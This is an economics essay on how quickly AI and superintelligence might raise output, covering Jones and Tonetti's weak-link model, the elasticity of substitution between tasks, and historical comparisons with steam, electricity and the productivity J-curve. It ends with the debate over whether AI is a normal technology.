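The baseline includes improvements in people's own work and other changes, such as better products. The capital share, s_K, is the share of the economy's work, measured by cost, that machines do. Productivity in US private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

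Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had improved as fast as they actually did. At least 87% of the productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of all tasks, while the other two thirds held output back. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, the loss would have been at least 50% in retail and software but only 20% in computer manufacturing. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly without new uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may not be true.

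A more serious weakness is how they measured automation. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, the automated share for private business was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

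In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results. In their March draft, halving ChatGPT's estimate of how fast firms automated tasks lowers the minimum gap between machine and human improvement from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The data would then no longer show that a freeze in 1950 would have done the economy much harm.

### Evidence on how well tasks replace one another

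The choice of σ matters about as much as the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 partly on earlier estimates of how easily machines as a whole replace workers. A review by Gechert and colleagues puts the average at 0.3, while two more recent papers report ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because some of the measured substitution comes from firms handing tasks over to machines.

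Jones and Tonetti also look at the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. If computing could easily substitute for other inputs, the enormous increase in computing power since 2000 should have raised that share. Instead, it fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is good evidence that computers have been a poor substitute for most other things the economy needs. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do those other things itself. The figures also date from 2024, so they include little of the recent boom in AI spending.

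### What unlimited output of some tasks would add

The model gives a simple formula for the gain from making part of the economy infinitely productive. Divide all tasks into those that AI would perform without limit and those that would stay as they are, with weights a and b. If ρ stands for (σ−1)/σ, output before the change satisfies:

Y^ρ = a·Y_AI^ρ + b·Y_rest^ρ

In a competitive market, each group's share of income equals its share of this sum. If the AI group earns a share s, the rest of the sum, b·Y_rest^ρ, equals (1−s)Y^ρ. When Y_AI becomes infinite, its term falls to zero because ρ is negative. The new output, Y′, therefore satisfies Y′^ρ = (1−s)Y^ρ, which gives:

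Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Infinite software would raise output by 0.9% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, and by 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does half of the work people are now paid to do, which is about a third of the economy. That would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. Even if AI made 95% of the economy infinitely productive, output would rise only about 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3.

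These gains are small partly because the formula holds the amount of the remaining tasks fixed. It assumes, for example, that no office worker who loses a job to AI becomes a nurse or an electrician. If all the freed workers and machines moved into the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the amount of those tasks would grow by a factor of 1/(1−s), and the exponent in the formula would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). The last column of the table shows how much this changes the result. All figures are multiples of current output.

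| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| One third (half of labour income) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 72 |

Actual gains would fall between the two columns for 0.3, because a server cannot comfort a patient and a former lawyer may make a poor electrician. If AI took over the work that earns half of labour income, and the displaced workers moved into the other jobs and doubled the number of people in them, while machines stayed where they were, output would rise by about 48%.

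The movement of workers also explains why Binder could expect twentyfold growth with one task in twenty left to people. The formula gives that result when freed workers move and σ is zero, meaning that tasks cannot replace one another at all. If nobody moved, the formula would give no gain at the same σ.

Jones published his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026. The journal's managing editor summarised it in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. In one of the post's examples, GDP rises by 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which the example counts as half of all inputs. This fits a σ of 0.2, so it is more pessimistic than the estimate of 19% for a third of the economy. The post adds that AI research might give people several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to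 them than growth. Abundance includes health, so people could gain much of it even if GDP rose only a little.

### Two simulations of the coming decades

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth year by year. New ideas improve machines, the improved machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model once with machines improving as they have in private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

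In their March draft, if the historical pattern continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend, and growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no difference for about 75 years. If they will, growth explodes about two centuries from now, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of the two economists' February talk.

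If all machines improved as fast as computers, they would improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Growth would start at 4.2%, pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060, unless people always had to do some essential tasks. Income cannot actually become infinite, so growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at twice its long-run average, so the intervals are more useful than the dates. Growth takes about 20 years to reach 10%, and income becomes infinite in less than 40.

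These numbers have changed between drafts, though the slow forecast has remained slow. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated the 2060 gain under the historical pattern at 19%. In his May talk, Jones lowered that to 15% and raised growth in 2040 from about 10% to 13% for the case where all machines improve like computers.

The two simulations differ because of a quantity called Φ, which measures how strongly extra output leads to new ideas and then to more output. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as:

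Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. For private business it is 1.7%, so Φ is about (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1. For computers it is about 4%, which makes Φ about 2. Growth accelerates until it explodes if Φ is above 1, but settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, if Φ is below 1. The exact value of Φ for private business is 0.95, so with population growth of 1%, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

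Because Φ is so close to 1, the distant forecast is extremely sensitive to inputs such as the automation rate. If that rate were half as high and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and growth would settle at 1.3% a year. Hammond criticised earlier models for this kind of knife edge. As in those models, it matters far less for the next few decades.

Both simulations extrapolate from machines that could do only some kinds of work, whereas a superintelligence could do nearly all cognitive work from the beginning. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how much the remaining tasks would hold back growth than for predicting dates.

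Jones also argues that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may let it cause harm sooner. When every link is essential, damaging one can do great harm. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might be able to hack the financial system long before AI could do enough tasks to make people rich.

### What happens when machines can do every task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if every task is automated, because output then depends only on machines, which can make more machines and keep improving. They agree with Binder on this point but disagree about whether, or how soon, full automation would happen. If people had to keep doing 5% of tasks forever, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year for that rate by introspection.

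Forecasters disagree in a similar way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, responded to Jones and Tonetti in July 2026. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. His claim about σ goes a little too far, because a low σ would also make an energy shortage more damaging, and he expects energy to be one of the remaining limits.

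McCluskey's better argument is that growth may not depend on the tasks left to humans. He accepts that people may go on caring for dementia patients or playing sports, but notes that Elon Musk could expand his businesses without those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot separate the tasks that industry needs from the ones it doesn't. Their economy produces a single good that people can consume, turn into machines or spend on research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows robot construction. In Binder's input-output tables, each industry needs only certain inputs, so factories and power plants could keep multiplying if the last human tasks were personal services.

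In that case, houses and medicines could become plentiful while care and teaching stayed scarce. People would spend most of their money on the scarce services, so GDP might grow slowly even while physical production grew rapidly. Plentiful goods would be a large part of abundance, but not all of it, since someone with dementia needs care as well as a house.

### Which tasks might stay human

Jones and Tonetti name five kinds of work that they think will probably stay with people for some decades:

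- night-time care for a confused dementia patient
- electrical work in old buildings under renovation
- teaching a kindergarten class
- sensitive business negotiations
- professional sport

McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The tasks face different obstacles to automation, and superintelligence would help more with some obstacles than with others.

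**Physical skill.** Rewiring an old building is hard for a machine because every wall is different. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, is often hard for machines, while chess and mathematics are easier for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies the paradox to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually does all essential work and labour's share of income approaches zero. Bara assumes that automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of cognitive work. If the supply of computing grew by 22% a year, AI could do all the cognitive work in Bara's example after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92.

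The 80-year gap depends mostly on slow growth in computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that pace could be sustained, a ten-million-fold gap would close in about 14 years. In Bara's model, workers keep a permanent share of income only if the supply of computing stops growing or if some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing. He gives no example of such a task.

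Bara's growth equation also shows how much σ matters. It sets σ at 1, so unlimited cognitive work could raise output without limit even if people did all the physical work forever. If the two kinds of work were equally important and computing grew by 20% a year, output would grow by 10% a year with no improvement in physical work.

Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, including the arts, music and sports. Spectators would still watch human sprinters even if a robot were faster. Better machines cannot remove this limit on automation, because the person is part of what the customer wants. But the limit applies mainly to services that people enjoy directly, and the supply of those services could grow considerably, because people who no longer had to work in offices could teach small classes or sit with patients.

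Many jobs also involve several kinds of task. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans. A superintelligence could take over much of the rest too, but patients might still want a person to explain a frightening diagnosis.

**Checking and approval.** *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the last weak link. Even if AI did 99% of all work, the need for people to check it would limit growth. With σ at 0.3 and the amount of checking fixed, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a sevenfold rise in output when AI does 99% of the work.

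Alignment would weaken this limit, since people check work most carefully when they can't rely on whoever did it. Some limit would remain, because an aligned system would still work under human oversight and some laws require a person's approval. But human checking wouldn't have to grow as fast as output. If the law allowed it, an official who had approved the design of one power plant could approve fifty copies with little extra work.

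### Whether AI could remove the last bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, even when a particular task is holding the economy back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model supports this objection. In the earlier example, a tenfold improvement in the machines' half of the economy left about 99.5% of income with the human half, so anyone who could automate the human tasks would have an enormous market.

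Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia reach a similar conclusion in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). In their model, firms need data to automate a task. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, investors put more capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps increasing. This is a serious objection to the idea that difficult tasks would stay difficult for a century, but it doesn't apply where customers insist on a person or the law requires one.

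Coey also questions the assumption that people and machines are alternatives within each task. An electrician with an AI adviser may finish a difficult job faster than either could alone. If tools like this made people 3% better each year at the last human tasks, long-run growth would be 3% instead of the 0.5% that Jones and Tonetti assume. This improvement would be modest compared with an industrial explosion, but over a century it would make people about 19 times richer instead of 1.6 times.

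Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third type of input. This alone would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti's model already counts the computers that run AI as capital. It would help only if digital workers could do tasks the model reserves for people. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

Research could also have weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and invention, describes work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who applies Baumol's cost disease to science. If some steps in research are hard to speed up, they limit how much AI can speed up the production of new ideas. The paper also mentions a 2026 growth model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

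*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that AI progress affects research. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of the same computers, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters when σ is below 1. In that case, adding copies of an AI that cannot perform some essential step would soon stop helping, whereas an AI that could perform the step would remove the bottleneck.

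For a superintelligence, the remaining steps would mostly be experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Their basic estimate is that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest current models, a shortage of computing power could still hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

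Cunningham and colleagues also calculate what AI would need to speed up its own progress without more people or computing power. Each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the effect has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it is increasing.

They warn that such an acceleration might stay narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where it can check the results quickly, without becoming much better at the rest of the economy's work. Even within AI research, one component can limit the gains from improving another. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

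A superintelligence would have broad abilities, which partly addresses this concern. It would still have to wait for some experiments. For example, it could not learn how a robot's joint wears out without testing one or having very good data on similar joints.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

The price of AI services and their share of income could help economists estimate σ. If AI became much cheaper at tasks it already did and its share of income fell, as happened with computers, σ would be below 1 for those tasks. A rising share would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that AI was replacing other inputs or that firms were using it for new tasks. Economists would need data on individual tasks to tell which. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much they spend on researchers,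 on experiments and on running AI models for research.

The pace of automation should be easier to observe once researchers have a more reliable measure than one round of queries to ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat their queries many times to estimate the error, but this would not catch a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time. Independent surveys of firms would be a better check.

At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, automating 95% of the tasks that people still do would take about 176 years. It would take 75 years at the computer industry's rate of about 4%, and a decade at about 30%. These rates are so far apart that a few years of good data after capable robots went on sale could show which forecast was closest.

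The effect on growth would also depend on which tasks still needed people. Industry could keep growing if those tasks were in hospitals and schools, although those services would stay scarce. Human tasks left in mines, chip plants or repair crews would slow the production of almost everything. A group of factories that made its own replacement parts and ran for several years without human labour would be much stronger evidence for an industrial explosion than any test of office work.

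## The view that firms and institutions would change slowly, as with electricity

A machine that could do every task would add nothing to output until people put it to work. Hospitals would have to decide what it was allowed to do, and companies would have to rearrange jobs and buildings around it. The slow-change view is that this would take decades, as it did with steam and electricity. This view doesn't assume that people will always do some tasks, so it could be right even if full automation were technically possible.

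### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects depend on how people adopt it, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

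They divide the process into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the technology's spread through the economy, along with the changes in organisations, laws and norms that this requires. The examples and obstacles in the table come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference in July 2025. The last column lists what a superintelligence might change.

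| Stage | Example | What slows it | What a superintelligence could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Explore many more ideas at once |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably, not just in a demonstration | Build and test the product, though some tests need real users |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and worries about safety | Teach the users, or do the work for them |
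| Diffusion | Products tailored closely to each person | Changes in organisations, laws and norms | Plan the changes, which people would still have to accept |

Slow adoption can also hold back innovation, because developers learn from a product's failures in use. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took two decades because each round of trials had to be safe. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguishes two causes of such delays: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults.

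Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest lags where mistakes can do serious harm. They once listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these programs still used statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, and tests can mislead. Epic, a maker of hospital software, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

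Diffusion can take even longer when many organisations have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also note that competition in law and scientific research can turn extra productivity into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many motions, the judge has more to read and the dispute is no easier to settle. A more capable AI would not fix this, because both sides would have it.

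### The version that accepts rapid progress

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. Some of their 2025 case therefore no longer holds once a superintelligence exists, including their claim that AI could not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Their argument about diffusion still applies because it does not depend on AI being weak. They write in their guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly.

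Narayanan and Kapoor also take powerful AI more seriously than the word "normal" suggests. Narayanan said in a talk that they accept the possibility of cognitive automation (World Bank, 2025, transcript). *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines company heads leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI systems, which the post's writer finds hard to see as normal.

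In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, joined by Rishi Bommasani, stated the position more clearly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed.

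Kapoor and his two colleagues use medicine as an example. Many people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the sceptics should also ask whether testing could be faster. In their view, many of the delays are limits that people have chosen, which makes their position more hopeful than a simple forecast that change will take several decades. But they were announcing a new research organisation, STABL, and most of its work on diffusion is still to come. The main evidence for slow change is still the history of earlier technologies.

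### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines were only about 1.5% of the country's capital. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts first estimated the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years, then raised it to about 100 in the published version (Crafts, 2004).

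One of his calculations shows why the effect was so modest. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so it saved about £37.7 million that year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. The calculation includes cheaper power from stationary engines, but not the gains from installing more of them or from the railways. Even with those included, steam never added as much to yearly growth as the 0.68 points that computing and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. A little under 0.2 points of that comes from how US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

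The slow adoption of steam is weaker evidence that organisations change slowly than it first appears. Early engines were inefficient, burning 30 pounds of coal for work that needed 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine, 5 pounds with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Staying with water power was cheaper for many mill owners. Crafts attributes much of the delay to the time it took to understand what steam could do, when science was still primitive. A superintelligence could probably shorten that kind of delay more than any other.

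Railways also spread much faster than stationary engines. The first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including its main trunk routes. Most railway companies were new businesses, so they did not have to reorganise an older one around the steam engine.

Electricity supports the slow-change view because motors worked well long before factories made good use of them. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains why this achieved almost nothing. The real improvement came from giving each machine its own small motor. Builders could then leave out the shafts and put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could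 arrange machines in the order materials moved through them.

The economist Paul David told this story in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving US factory machinery. They did not reach half until about 40 years after the first central power stations opened. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, a tribute to David, notes that homes were slow as well, with only 3% having electric lighting by the turn of the century, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

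US manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used grew by less than 1% a year for roughly three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a widely shared cause such as electricity, though electricity may not explain the whole increase.

David's article was meant to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked, the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David thought that firms had bought computers before learning how to reorganise around them. Crafts argues instead that computers affected productivity quite quickly by historical standards, and that people had expected too much of them. The historian Niall Kishtainy agrees with Crafts in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Kishtainy expects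 AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict.

Adoption lags also appear to have become shorter. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Electricity's 40-year lag is therefore a poor forecast for AI.

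However, a technology can arrive in a country without being widely used there. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. This matters because abundance has to be widely shared.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganising a business takes work, and accountants rarely record the result as an asset. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that measured productivity therefore falls while firms are investing in new methods and rises once the methods pay off. A graph of it looks like the letter J.

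Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. The new methods then raise the output of the whole staff by 15%.

| Year | Workers producing goods | Workers redesigning the firm | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
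| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 and later | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

In the first two years, productivity seems to fall by 10%, although the staff are working as hard as before, because the accounts leave out the asset they are building, which is worth 20 units of output. From the third year, the figures overstate productivity. If an asset of this kind has to earn 20% a year to be worth having, 4 of the 15 extra units are an ordinary return on the hidden investment, and only 11 are a true gain in productivity. About a third of the way through the fourth year, the firm has recovered the 20 units it gave up.

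Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once they allowed for hidden investment connected with computers. The J-curve therefore gives good reason not to dismiss a technology because early statistics are disappointing. But people can also use it to excuse weak results by blaming investment that nobody has measured. Direct evidence of the investment, such as the hours staff spend on redesign and training, would help to distinguish a slow success from a failure.

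The dip in the example is also a real loss, because customers get 10% fewer goods for two years. A superintelligence could make this loss much smaller by doing most of the redesign itself. If it needed only two of the firm's workers for four months, the firm would lose about 0.7 units of output instead of 20. Most of the remaining delay would come from staff learning the new methods and from replacing any equipment that had to change.

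### How far AI had spread by late 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

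These figures describe people using today's systems, which still need a lot of checking and direction, so they are weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt a superintelligence that could do the whole job. They do show that buying an AI service is much easier than making money from it. Profits may be flat because firms are at the bottom of a J-curve, or because many have found no valuable use for AI.

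Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from counting different things. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that number had apparently only doubled a year later. They distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

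The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent, reads the evidence very differently. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious hospitals and courts, which buy software through committees, while individual doctors and lawyers simply start using a chatbot. It expects the boldest users to set the pace.

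Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a doctor who uses AI may only be using it to transcribe notes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both sides have a point, because staff can adopt a tool without their employer's help but usually cannot reorganise a hospital. In the comparison with electricity, a doctor with a chatbot is closer to a factory owner who has replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts.

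### Whether superintelligence would spread faster than electricity

The two camps found more agreement than they had expected in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, while working faster and more cheaply. Both expect that until strong AGI exists, industries will hand tasks to AI gradually, as they learn which systems to trust. Both agree that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, AI would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

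This concession matters because a superintelligence would exceed the standard for strong AGI, but it covers only AI that has been deployed as well as developed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI depends on the system's environment as well as its design, and that nobody could build it without long feedback from the real world. If they are right, some of the slow work of spreading AI through firms and institutions would already be done by the time a superintelligence existed. If a laboratory could build one without that feedback, the work would still lie ahead, but the superintelligence could help with it.

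Unlike an electric motor, a superintelligence could study how a firm works, design and simulate a new arrangement, and write the instructions for each employee. It could also train thousands of people at once, at any hour and at each person's own pace. These abilities could shorten the kind of delay that David described.

Many firms might not have to reorganise at first. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because it resembles a person in some ways, so a lawyer can consult it much as he would a paralegal. A superintelligence could join a company as a remote worker, with an email account and access to the usual software. *Lab vs. Life* similarly argues that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies.

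The new worker would still have to learn how the company operates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of this knowledge exists only in employees' heads. A superintelligence could interview the whole staff in an afternoon and watch the work as it happened, so learning it should take weeks or months rather than decades. But employees who expected to lose their jobs might not be very helpful.

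Such substitution would also have limited benefits. An insurance company that gave every clerk's job to an AI would save on wages but keep its old forms, departments and approval steps. It would have to redesign the business to get the larger gains, and if it didn't, it would eventually lose customers to a company that had.

New firms could therefore make a bigger difference than advice to old ones. An AI-run accounting firm that started with 1% of the market and doubled its share every year would have 64% after six years, even if no existing firm changed. The railways suggest that new companies can build around a technology quickly. Binder's model relies on the same idea, with a separate automated sector that starts very small and could double total output.

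*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to the whole comparison with electricity. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, while AI can replace the thinking behind the action, and that past failures to predict a radical change do not prove that one will never happen. As a warning, it cites chess, where Garry Kasparov argued for two decades after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 that a person and a computer together were stronger than the best computer alone. By about 2013, however, the person had become useless.

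The chess example is good evidence against assuming that AI will always need human help to do its best work. It is less useful for predicting diffusion, because a chess program does not need a licence, an insurer or a customer's consent. The reply accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, and are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but it dismisses slow adoption as a fact about institutions rather than AI. That distinction matters for judging how remarkable AI is. It matters much less for abundance, because patients do not benefit from a new treatment until hospitals offer it.

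### What would still take years

A hospital has to know who will pay if an AI harms a patient. Malpractice law and professional codes make doctors responsible for their decisions, which gives them good reason to hand work over to an AI slowly. Alignment would reduce accidents, but insurers and customers would also need evidence that the system was aligned before they trusted it.

Showing that a product rarely fails takes a lot of use. If the chance of a failure is p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. At 50,000 miles per car each year, a fleet of 100 cars would take 60 years to drive that far, while 10,000 cars would take about seven months.

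The public might refuse to allow 10,000 cars until the company had evidence that they were safe, so trust and use would have to grow together. A superintelligence could shorten the process with better simulations, or with designs that engineers could mathematically prove safe. But simulations would help only if people trusted them, and seven months of driving could not reveal a side effect that takes ten years to appear, however large the fleet.

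It makes sense for a firm to keep long-lived equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. Suppose an old plant makes a product for $70 a unit, not counting what its owner already spent to build it. A new plant that could make the same product for $80 a unit, including construction, would not be worth building. If better technology cut the new plant's cost to $60 a unit, the owner would gain by scrapping the old plant immediately.

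Superintelligence could lead firms to replace existing equipment sooner by making the alternatives much cheaper. If the improvement were too small to justify scrapping plants early, and plants lasted 20 years, firms would replace only about 5% of them each year. Even if early replacement were profitable, firms would have to wait for someone to build the new plants.

**Customers' habits.** Most people do not rearrange their lives around a new product in its first year. In a conversation summarised by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan called adaptation the last and most time-consuming step. A superintelligent assistant could require less adaptation than earlier technologies, because people could tell it what they wanted in ordinary words. Some would still prefer a familiar doctor or shop, and an aligned AI would not manipulate them into switching.

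Some institutions face little or no competition that would push them to change quickly. New firms can't easily replace an air traffic control system, because all aircraft in the same airspace must follow compatible instructions. Courts don't compete for most of their cases, and law or public funding often protects hospitals and schools from new rivals. These institutions provide a large part of what people need for a good life, but the people most eager to adopt AI have the least power to speed up change in them. An AI could prepare a detailed plan for modernising air traffic control, including the software and training, but governments, airlines and unions would have to agree to it.

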